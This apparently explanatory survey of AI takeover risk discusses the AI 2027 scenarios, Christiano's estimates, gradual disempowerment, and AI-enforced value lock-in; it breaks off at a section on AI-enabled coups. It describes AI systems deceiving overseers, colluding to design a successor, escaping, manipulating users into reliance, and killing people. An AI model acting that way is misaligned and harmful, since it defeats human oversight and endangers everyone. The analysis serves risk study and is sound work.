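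In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells leaders in Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries build robot factories very quickly. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AI systems with a single successor that is supposed to serve everyone but actually serves the two misaligned systems that designed it. In mid-2030 the successor decides people are too much of an obstacle and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

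The takeover happens much earlier than the deaths. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, three months after Agent-4 appeared and two and a half years before the attack. Between that month and the attack, most people get richer and trust AI more. Agent-5 gets most of its power from people who choose to give it more authority, so the scenario depends at least as much on persuasion as on weapons.

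In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside experts. They question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people would quickly notice any serious plotting. It is also weaker than Agent-4, speeding up research about 20 times rather than 70. To protect the American lead, the president moves other companies' computing power to OpenBrain, increasing its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

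In the slowdown ending, people eventually build AI they can trust and begin to settle the solar system. But along the way, a small group of executives and officials holds enormous power. Davidson and colleagues describe how such a group could stage a coup, with the superhuman AI it controls seizing power on its behalf. Kokotajlo and his co-authors stress that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They found it harder to write than the race ending because they had to reach a good outcome from a very bad start. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that one of them, Thomas Larsen, has since called for slowing development so that it takes perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This would require the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each could verify.

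### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Christiano thinks something similar could soon happen in reality. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, and led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if developers move as fast as they can.

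He gave shorter-term figures in a podcast interview a few days later, speaking as a private citizen. He estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence built in such a race would have a more than 30% chance of taking over. Christiano also thinks no single method now available has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

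Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes a higher figure of "maybe 20 percent" within a year, but this includes people whose lives are disrupted by collateral damage as well as takeover. Wilkins also asks why someone who believes this would sit on OpenAI's board. That may be a fair question about Christiano's choices, but it tells us little about whether his estimate is right.

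*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's account of how a takeover could happen as a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident. In this scenario, a group of AI agents gains effective control of the company that built them and copies itself outside. Billions of copies then take control of systems that depend on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months, though he is very uncertain about the timing.

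He also doubts that companies could stop in time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his argument that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, a company might pause because its systems looked dangerous, and a foreign government might then steal them and continue the work.

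In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano thought the most likely danger was a world in which very few people understood the most important fields. He has since become more alarmed, and one of the reasons he cites is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. These results are good evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but they provide little evidence about its goals. His percentages are personal judgments, and he admits that few people share his view that companies should pause algorithmic work now.

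The defenders are unsure about different steps in the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident about the outcome but decline to predict when it will come. Christiano gives superintelligence within a year only a one in three chance, so much of his doubt about the coming year concerns the speed of progress. Kokotajlo and his co-authors are unsure whether people would catch a deceptive system. In their story Agent-4 gets caught, but they think it very plausible that a real system would not be. They also concede that a misaligned system might try to escape early, for example if it found its successor hard to control. An early escape could give people a warning that they would not get from a patient system.

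### Can intelligence overcome physical limits?

Luuk argues that a superintelligence would still have to wait for experiments. It might think of a new material in seconds, but someone or something has to make the material and test it. To study this, Luuk simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing one idea after another. An agent's intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available idea instead of a random one. If r is the share of ideas that are productive, the smarter agent's advantage in speed is:

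(β_high + (1 − β_high) × r) ÷ (β_low + (1 − β_low) × r)

If one idea in ten is productive, a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 finds its next productive idea about 4.8 times (0.91 ÷ 0.19) as fast as an ordinary agent with β = 0.1. As productive ideas become rarer, this advantage rises towards a limit of nine times. The time each test takes matters even more. In the simulations, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time in a physical field, where tests were slow, but only 9.4 in a digital one.

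The limit of nine depends on the numbers Luuk chose. If the ordinary agent had β = 0.01, the limit would be 90, and nobody knows which value best describes human scientists. The simulated agents also test one idea at a time, while a company could run thousands of experiments at once. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in digital fields, including hacking and much of AI research. The paper counts a process as fast only if it takes between minutes and a couple of weeks. Its argument is therefore a serious challenge to Bostrom's fast takeoff, but less so to *AI 2027*, where the takeover takes months and people help to build the robot factories afterwards.

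Steckler objects that AI would find it much harder to seize military power than many safety researchers suggest. He agrees that poorly controlled AI is dangerous, especially in armed forces, but thinks talk of overthrown governments could distract from more immediate threats. A possible reply from Cotra's account is that AI would not need to defeat an army that already depended on it. The disagreement is then about how much authority armed forces would give to AI. Luuk's results suggest that requiring AI to wait for permission is a useful defence. When simulated agents in a digital field had to do so at certain points, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. This would help only as long as AI could not bypass or manipulate the people giving permission.

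### Would AI systems work together?

A takeover could also fail if AI systems did not cooperate. Different companies' systems might have different goals, and one system could gain by exposing another. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and a warning from it might have saved humanity. Instead the two make a deal, because each expects to get more from the other than from people. *AI 2027* supposes that superintelligent systems could make such deals binding by designing a successor together.

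The case for a rapid takeover depends heavily on this assumption. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores an alternative in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind. Copies of the same model would probably find it easier to cooperate than different models would, since they share training and have similar goals. But even copies need a way to communicate. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-4 give themselves away after the company cuts off their shared memory. Keeping AI systems isolated from one another from the start might therefore make a conspiracy much harder.

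### Does every step have to hold?

Critics also point out that a long chain of uncertain steps can be much less likely than any single step. Luuk sets out six conditions for a fast catastrophe and argues that disagreements come down to which condition seems implausible. But the conditions include alternatives, since an AI could either already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly. Luuk presents the full set as sufficient for a catastrophe, so blocking this route would not rule out others, including slower ones.

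The first step also makes several of the others more likely. If AI research speeds up greatly, people have less time to check the systems, and a hidden goal is more likely to go unnoticed. Companies will also build many powerful systems, and a takeover would occur if every step held for just one of them. But each failed attempt would give people another chance to recognise the danger and stop.

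## The case for a gradual takeover

A gradual takeover may involve no attempt to seize power, and so no failed attempt that could warn people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system wanted power. Companies, ministries and households would replace people with AI wherever it did a job better or more cheaply. Over the years, these separate decisions would leave people with little say over anything important. Christiano described a similar drift in a 2019 essay.

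Kulveit and colleagues think states, markets and cultures have served people fairly well so far largely because they depended on people's work, taxes and consent. A conference version of their paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguishes explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit protection people get because institutions depend on them. This protection has worked even under governments that nobody could vote out. In the comments on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a defender of the argument noted that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, but only while they depended on those citizens economically. AI could remove that dependence even if people's legal rights stayed in place.

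### The economy, culture and the state

Companies currently pay people because they need their work, and they make what people want because people spend their wages on it. Labour also spreads income widely because, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out, nobody can accumulate brains the way an investor accumulates capital. But once AI does a job better, a company that keeps its human staff has higher costs than its rivals.

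People and AI would probably work together for some time first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers what happens if such teams outcompete people working alone while the AI distorts its human partners' judgment. A growing share of important work would then reflect values that the people doing it don't really hold. If AI later replaced the human partners too, the economy could keep growing while people's share of spending shrank. People might still be richer than they are today and lose only relative influence. In a worse version, AI-run companies outbid people for energy and land, and people can no longer afford what they need.

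Culture depends on people because they create it and pass it on. A belief that stopped a community from growing food would disappear along with the community. Davidson doubts much of the wider argument but thinks this is a great point, since cultural evolution has so far had to keep people productive and alive. AI can now write, compose and provide companionship, and ideas could spread from one AI system to another without helping people. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, warned in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that culture could drift in directions that harm people. People would eventually live in a culture made mostly by AI, which would shape what they want, including how much control they want to keep.

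Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and people can refuse. Researchers compare a government that no longer needs its people to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments living on taxes from AI would likewise lose their reasons to look after people, and should therefore pass such taxes while they still have those reasons. The comparison has limits, since Norway has stayed a democracy despite its oil. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, which supports the paper's point about acting early.

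In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one coauthor imagined a government that starts using a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some officials want the AI to care about world peace and others want it to put their own country first, so it gets conflicting instructions, which factions keep rewriting. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalized, although nobody intended this.

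### How a loss in one domain spreads to the others

People normally use their strength in one domain to defend a weakened position in another. For example, workers who lose their bargaining power can vote for protection, and voters can shame a government that ignores them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken all of these defences at the same time.

In a hypothetical country, the law requires a person to decide every disputed insurance claim. AI can settle claims for a tenth of the cost, and insurers in a neighboring country already use it. The domestic insurers cut their staff to the legal minimum, leaving a few employees who each approve several hundred AI decisions a day. The claims handlers' union loses most of its members and the money it used to spend defending the law.

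The insurers and their AI suppliers spend some of their savings on advertising and sponsored news. Customers get used to AI assistants that are polite and answer at once. After ten years, most people think human decisions are slow and probably biased, and politicians who defend the law sound old-fashioned.

By then, the finance ministry collects more tax from AI suppliers than from office workers, and the suppliers are threatening to move across the border. Parliament repeals the law with a bill drafted by AI. The government then buys the same systems to decide pensions and benefits, so thousands of officials lose their jobs too. Many of the people who now depend on those benefits can no longer strike because they have no jobs.

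Each step in this story had a reasonable justification, such as lower premiums or faster decisions. But Davidson asks why the feedback should run in this direction. The three domains start out working fairly well, so each could just as well protect the other two. In the first year, the voters in the example still had wages, a union and a sympathetic public, and they could have strengthened the law. David Krueger, another co-author, replied that closely linked domains can also go wrong together. That is true, but it doesn't show whether they will. The push toward failure has to come from competition, which here means the insurers across the border. If the two countries had agreed on a common rule, the domestic insurers would have had far less reason to fight the law.

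### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different gradual route to disaster, called accumulative risk, and contrasts it with the usual "decisive" accounts of a sudden catastrophe caused by superintelligence. In the accumulative case, AI causes many smaller harms, each of which may be local and look manageable. These harms spread through connected systems, make one another worse, and weaken society's ability to recover. Past a certain threshold, even a modest shock can cause a collapse that people can't undo.

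Her example is set in 2040 and combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fake content is so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate, and hackers use household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments can't organise a joint response because nobody trusts them or each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

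In Kulveit's account, the power stays on and the economy may be growing faster than ever, but it no longer serves people. In Kasirzadeh's account, the systems stop working for everyone and nobody necessarily ends up in control, so her scenario is a catastrophe but not a takeover. The two dangers also need different defences. Kasirzadeh wants regulators in each sector to share data and watch for harms that are building up, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. This might prevent a blackout, but it would not help people whose work is no longer needed.

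Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Although the pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, most of those economies recovered, so it gives little reason to think such shocks are irreversible. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulations. Without these, it will be hard to say how close any society is to the threshold, or whether the threshold exists. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) also criticises both gradual accounts for leaving out the ways societies push back.

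### Would aligned AI advisers prevent it?

Perhaps the most obvious reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people could ask AI for help, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in the LessWrong discussion. Suppose developers have aligned each AI system with its user. Before adopting a new way of running a company or a country, its leaders would ask their AI what would happen. If it predicted that they would lose all their power, they would choose something else. They would not need to cooperate with one another, because each leader's selfish wish to keep power would be enough. Greenblatt does worry that a few people could use AI to seize power, but he sees this as a different problem.

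One author admitted that the paper had not directly addressed this objection. He replied that advice may not be enough when everyone is competing, and that if cooperation requires large sacrifices, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open." The insurers in the example could all have excellent advisers who correctly explain that replacing the staff will eventually weaken everyone's position, but that any insurer that refuses alone will go bankrupt first. Another defender of the paper doubted that leaders would have time to ask for advice. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to think will lose to one that doesn't.

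Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was torn. He suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI built to satisfy foolish preferences won't create wisdom out of nothing. Someone may want a good future but also want to avoid causing trouble or questioning a cherished belief. An AI can follow the second wish and still leave that person unhappy or dead. Developers could build AI that favours people's wiser preferences, but it would then be changing the people it is supposed to obey. Byrnes also thinks it may not be enough for only some people to be wise. If half of the decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty against reckless competition and the other half refuse, the competition continues.

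Kulveit's own reply is that companies and governments, rather than individuals, develop and run most AI systems, and they will want AI advisers that serve the institution. He imagines a citizen whose wise AI confirms that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because government-aligned systems are watching, and offers mental health tips instead.

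An adviser can also reduce a person's power simply by being useful. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models someone who gets advice from an AI and is always free to ignore it. Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, someone who starts out ignoring the advice follows it about 60% of the time after ten rounds, and eventually about 83% of the time. Oberman compares this to a driver who stops checking the directions and a year later can't find the way alone.

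An AI that gets its reward from the user's approval may have an incentive to build this reliance deliberately if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI following its best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Regularly wiping the AI's memory can remove the incentive. Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and the model leaves out people who learn from advice and then make a better plan of their own. It also has little bearing on an AI that cares about its user's independence. But companies often judge products by whether users like them, so an adviser rewarded for approval is a realistic concern.

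This weakens Greenblatt's objection but doesn't defeat it. Good advisers would make it much less likely that people gradually lose power without realising it. They would be less help to people who understand the problem but would lose too much by acting alone, or who prefer advisers that flatter them.

### Would owning capital keep people powerful?

Davidson's main economic objection is that somebody has to own the machines. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies and land, and AI could invest the income for them. All income would go to human owners unless AI systems earned money themselves, in which case competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax their income at more than 50%. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability for AI agents, similarly argues that someone has to receive the returns from automation,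 and that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and share out the gains.

Very few people would own enough for this to protect them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that workers have historically benefited when the rich accumulated capital. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so more hammers make hands more valuable. If robots can do everything workers do, this stops, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Workers' share of US income already fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026).

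About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The highest on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation without redistribution could push the coefficient to about 0.95, and higher still if the rich keep saving more and earning better returns. They conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop this.

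In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge doubts that even the owners of capital would stay in charge. He compares them to the European landowners who had most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began but became minor players within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways, often built by newcomers. Investors can't easily buy a share of every new company, so the original owners would capture only part of the growth. If 1% of the capital passes to newcomers in each economic generation, the original owners' share after n generations is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below half after 69. Millidge thinks the actual rate has been closer to 50% than to 1%, and at 50% the original owners would have about 3% left after five generations.

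The calculation shows that old owners can lose out to new ones, but in the Industrial Revolution the new owners were also people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to own property themselves. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead to this, since a person can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. Millidge also sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents, though he thinks mistakes or a slow increase in autonomy could produce them.

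Kulveit's point about management is harder to answer, because it applies even if people own everything. Shareholders already find it difficult to control the managers of companies they barely understand. If AI managed those companies, thought faster than the owners and coordinated easily with other AI, people could own the economy without directing it. One critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that today's shareholders have little idea what their companies are doing and still receive most of the profits. This is fair for countries where courts enforce shareholders' rights, but Kulveit notes that people without wages would depend much more on the state for that enforcement. If they lost their investments, they would have no earnings to fall back on and might starve.

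Kulveit also doubts that people who hold formal power will always keep real power. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who once had great influence over them and now has almost none. A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. If the comparison holds, people might give up control peacefully only after AI had taken it by force somewhere else, which would look more like a rapid takeover. The commenter conceded that persuasion also mattered. The French court read Voltaire because he was wittier than any writer who flattered it, and some aristocrats came to agree with their critics.

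### Alignment, distribution or coordination?

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He thinks everyone could lose power even if alignment is solved, but considers this about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He can't see why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, especially if truthful AI was warning them.

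Another critic asked for a simple story in which each step is plausible and AI, rather than shareholders or dictators, ends up with the power. The critic also asked what would stop a politician from winning votes by pointing out that people were starving while the economy built gold statues of AI gods. Krueger answers that leaders may accept a bad bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI does as it pleases afterwards, and that anyone who refused would fall behind in the meantime.

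Davidson also tried to construct such a story. In his version, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and hundreds of firms adapt AI for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they use more than 99% of the resources they handle for things of no value to people. Users prefer AI that plays down the problem, and they come to believe that the AI's projects are worthwhile. The leaders are too numerous and too hostile to one another to agree on a remedy. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He suspects that such half-aligned AI would not last, because people could have millions of AI researchers work on improving it.

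Some of this disagreement is about what "alignment" means. In the usual sense, AI can be perfectly aligned with insurers and ministries while the public loses its influence. If alignment means serving humanity's considered interests, gradual disempowerment is a failure of alignment by definition. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that AI that lets people correct it would solve the problem, but it would still matter which people could correct it.

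Davidson's objection also matters less to ordinary people than it first appears. If a few hundred owners and officials kept control, most people would still have lost theirs, which would be a takeover. The problem would then be distribution, and governments could act early by taxing capital and spreading ownership. If competition takes control away from even the owners, the main problem becomes coordination, because they would need enforceable agreements with their rivals. The distribution problem can lead to the coordination problem. *By Default Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* argues that a small ruling group would have less reason to care about everyone else, which makes slow catastrophes more likely. The case that distribution will be the first problem is stronger, because it requires only that AI replaces most work and that ownership stays roughly as unequal as it is now.

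### Would it be harmful if people agreed to it?

People might give up control willingly, and Davidson thinks they could be right to do so. Human leaders are often selfish and incompetent, and he compares letting people make big decisions when much better AI exists to letting a ten-year-old make them. A group's loss of power also need not leave its members worse off. A commenter on Millidge's essay noted that many aristocrats profited from the Industrial Revolution, and some became industrialists.

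In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats AI gaining power and people losing it as separate events, and asks what would have to be true for one to cause the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers one answer, defining permanent disempowerment as people losing both their influence over important decisions and any realistic means of regaining it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. By this standard, a city that lets AI run its hospitals has lost nothing essential if it can still change the system's goals or replace it, but it has lost something if nobody remembers how to run a hospital and no court will hear a complaint, even if the hospitals are excellent.

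Oberman's model supports a stricter view, based on a tradition in political philosophy in which people are unfree if someone else could overrule them at will, even if that never happens. On this view, a society under kind and competent AI rulers has lost its freedom from the start. Many people would accept this loss in exchange for better health and less war, and they would not obviously be wrong.

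Their agreement would count for less if AI had shaped it. In the insurance example, the public stopped wanting human decisions after companies that gained from the change spent ten years paying for advertising and pleasant AI assistants. People can also agree only for themselves, but voters who hand their government to AI in 2040 make the choice for children born in 2060, who may want human government back.

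## Lock-in: futures that cannot be undone

Lock-in is an outcome that no later generation can undo, however it came about. The end of human government would be a lock-in, not just an experiment, if neither the children born in 2060 nor any later generation could vote it back in. An army, a deceptive AI system or a long series of sensible laws could each cause lock-in. It doesn't require a takeover, since every government in the world might freely sign a treaty that its successors could never leave.

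### What counts as lock-in

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves one without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime gains global power and forces people into extremely constrained lives.

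Ord also distinguishes dystopias by who wants them. A small group may enforce one on everyone else, most people may want it because they are misguided, or nobody may want it. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, imagined an example of the last kind, a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this system, but each keeps it going out of fear of the others.

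The philosopher William MacAskill uses a neutral term, value lock-in. His 2022 book, quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, defines it as any event that makes one value system, or one set of value systems, last for an extremely long time. A world government could cause lock-in, and so could the first settlers in space, if their laws permanently fixed who may use other planets.

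In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain moment if its long-run course was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes is likely afterwards. Human extinction is a lock-in by this definition. They are most concerned about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a small part of the original range and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

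They decided against another of Ord's phrases, that key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change", because it doesn't specify who would be making the change. For example, a ruler might be able to free everyone with a single order but be certain never to give it. MacAskill considers this a central case, and in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he prefers "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". He also considers what would happen if the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the distant future could still depend on which country had won.

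The definition based on uncertainty, as its authors admit, treats a dictator's rash decision the same as the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already heard most of the arguments. Calling something a lock-in therefore doesn't mean it is bad. For example, permanent slavery and a permanent end to slavery would both be lock-ins.

Values, rulers and institutions can each stay fixed while the others change. An immortal dictator might rule for ten thousand years and change his mind about everything. AI guards might protect a constitution for just as long while parties and popular opinions changed. A society might keep one moral code under many rulers if each generation could choose the beliefs of the next. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than whether a particular person or regime survives.

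Writers also disagree about how long a lock-in has to last. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in might come about, counts features that stay stable for centuries as locked in. Finnveden and colleagues use "global value lock-in" only for periods of at least millions of years, and Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, refers to billions. The new claim about AI concerns these much longer periods. Three centuries of tyranny would be dreadful, but political ideas have lasted for centuries without AI. The American constitution, for example, has kept some of its founders' values in force since 1789.

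### How AI could make an institution permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but it doesn't assume superintelligence. The paper argues that with such AI, people could preserve a detailed specification of their values, build an institution of AI systems that carries it out faithfully, and protect that institution from disruption. The institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

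Founders who want to preserve their values have so far had to rely on writing, which leaves out most of what they think. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would make of a technology invented last year. With AGI, founders could store a whole mind, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed difficult cases with them until it could predict their answers. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever it disagreed about the American constitution. The stored mind could defend democracy or a ban on certain weapons, but also one religion or the wishes of one family. Keeping copies in many places would protect it from any local accident.

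To carry out the founders' goals faithfully, the AI systems must share them, so somebody has to solve the alignment problem first. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. The systems could be roughly as capable as people, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid anyone to build faster, less reliable ones.

Even well-aligned systems might change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision. It could regularly return its working systems to an earlier, tested state, and have copies that had seen less of the world check those that had seen more. It could also give many copies the same facts in different orders and adopt the majority's answer. If an argument kept changing the systems' minds, the institution could keep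 them from seeing it. In the extreme, it could preserve even incoherent values by stopping all philosophy and technological progress, so that nobody examined them.

**Preventing disruption.** The assumption here is that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. AI systems do all the essential work, so people can't bring it down by going on strike or refusing orders. Rebels would have to attack it, and the institution could afford to watch everyone. In 2022, eight advanced chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, rented for $10 an hour. Using that much computing power to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $87,600 a year, and watching eight billion people would have cost several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per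 decade. The yearly cost per person would drop to about $300 after ten years at the fastest rate, or to about $400 after thirty years at the slowest.

The institution might not need to watch people so closely. It would mainly have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. People could probably say whatever they liked, since their opinions wouldn't threaten anyone.

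Each step is meant to remove forces that have upset earlier regimes:

| Past cause of change | Historical example | What would remove it | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | New leaders changed the ideology of communist states | Minds that don't age and can be copied | Preserving the values |
| New ideas | Printing helped to spread Protestantism | Resets, checks by other copies, limits on inquiry | Carrying them out faithfully |
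| Revolt from within the regime | Armies have staged coups or allowed them | AI soldiers and officials that share the regime's goals | Carrying them out faithfully |
| Popular revolt | Revolutions have overthrown governments | Surveillance and overwhelming force | Preventing disruption |
| Foreign attack | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | World government or uncontested dominance | Preventing disruption |
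| New technology | Farming favoured more hierarchical societies | A lead too large to lose, or no major inventions left to make | Preventing disruption |

The historical evidence is mixed on how much death limits dictatorships. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators seem to lose power for other reasons first, so immortality would do little for a ruler whose generals could still overthrow him.

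### How reliable would it have to be?

If an institution has the same risk p of failing every year, its chance of lasting a million years is (1 − p)^1,000,000. For that chance to be 50%, p must be about 0.00007%, or one in 1.4 million. A government with a 1% yearly risk has a 50% chance of lasting 69 years. The historical record is too short to confirm that any institution is reliable enough, because five thousand years without a failure would still be compatible with a risk hundreds of times too high.

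Natural disasters alone could exceed this allowance of 0.00007% a year. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. That is 0.0001% a year, which would leave the institution only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The institution therefore has to be more resilient than humanity is now, and Finnveden and colleagues argue reasonably that it would be. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills crops, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

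Errors inside the institution are easier to reduce. Suppose each copy of an AI judge gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, and three copies vote. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Five copies reduce the error rate to about 0.001%, and seven to about 0.00003%. If the institution made one decision a year that could destroy it, seven copies would give it at least an even chance of lasting a million years. If it made a million such decisions a year, it would need only fifteen. Ordinary data storage uses the same principle with more efficient codes, which is why the paper presents the preservation of information as one of the most solid parts of its argument.

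An institution can also start out less reliable than this. In what MacAskill describes as "lock-in escape velocity", a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. If the government had a 95% chance of getting through each period, it would have about a 42% chance of getting through all seventeen. The requirement that yearly risk keep falling is therefore much easier to meet than it looks, though the later periods are enormously long and nobody knows whether 95% is realistic for them. On this view, the point of no return could come decades before anyone had the technology for a permanent regime.

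### Routes into lock-in

A rapid takeover could lead to lock-in because it would leave one or a few AI systems without opposition. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, there are soon almost no people left to oppose the AI. *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't examine whether a misaligned AI could keep its own goals stable. Like a human founder, such an AI would have to keep its goals from drifting and build successors that shared them. If it failed, the world would keep changing, but people would still have no say in how.

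After a gradual takeover, values might settle without anyone planning it. Finnveden and colleagues think this could happen if inventors ran out of major technologies to discover, people stopped ageing, and AI could serve any goal equally well. New inventions and generations would no longer displace old values, and no set of values would have a competitive advantage. Whatever arrangement people had drifted into by then could last. It might resemble Alexander's society, in which everyone would like to stop but would be worse off doing so alone.

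Space settlement could also cause lock-in. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever reaches them first can keep them indefinitely. MacAskill points out that even a fair auction of them would favour whoever happened to be richest at the time.

### AI-enabled coups

A few people could also seize power with AI that obeys them. This route fits the argument for lock-in most closely, because these people would already have goals to preserve and AI systems that would pursue them.

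Anyone who stages a coup today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and the coup can collapse if enough of them refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, so that a very small group, or even one person, could overthrow an established democracy. They identify three ways AI would make this easier.

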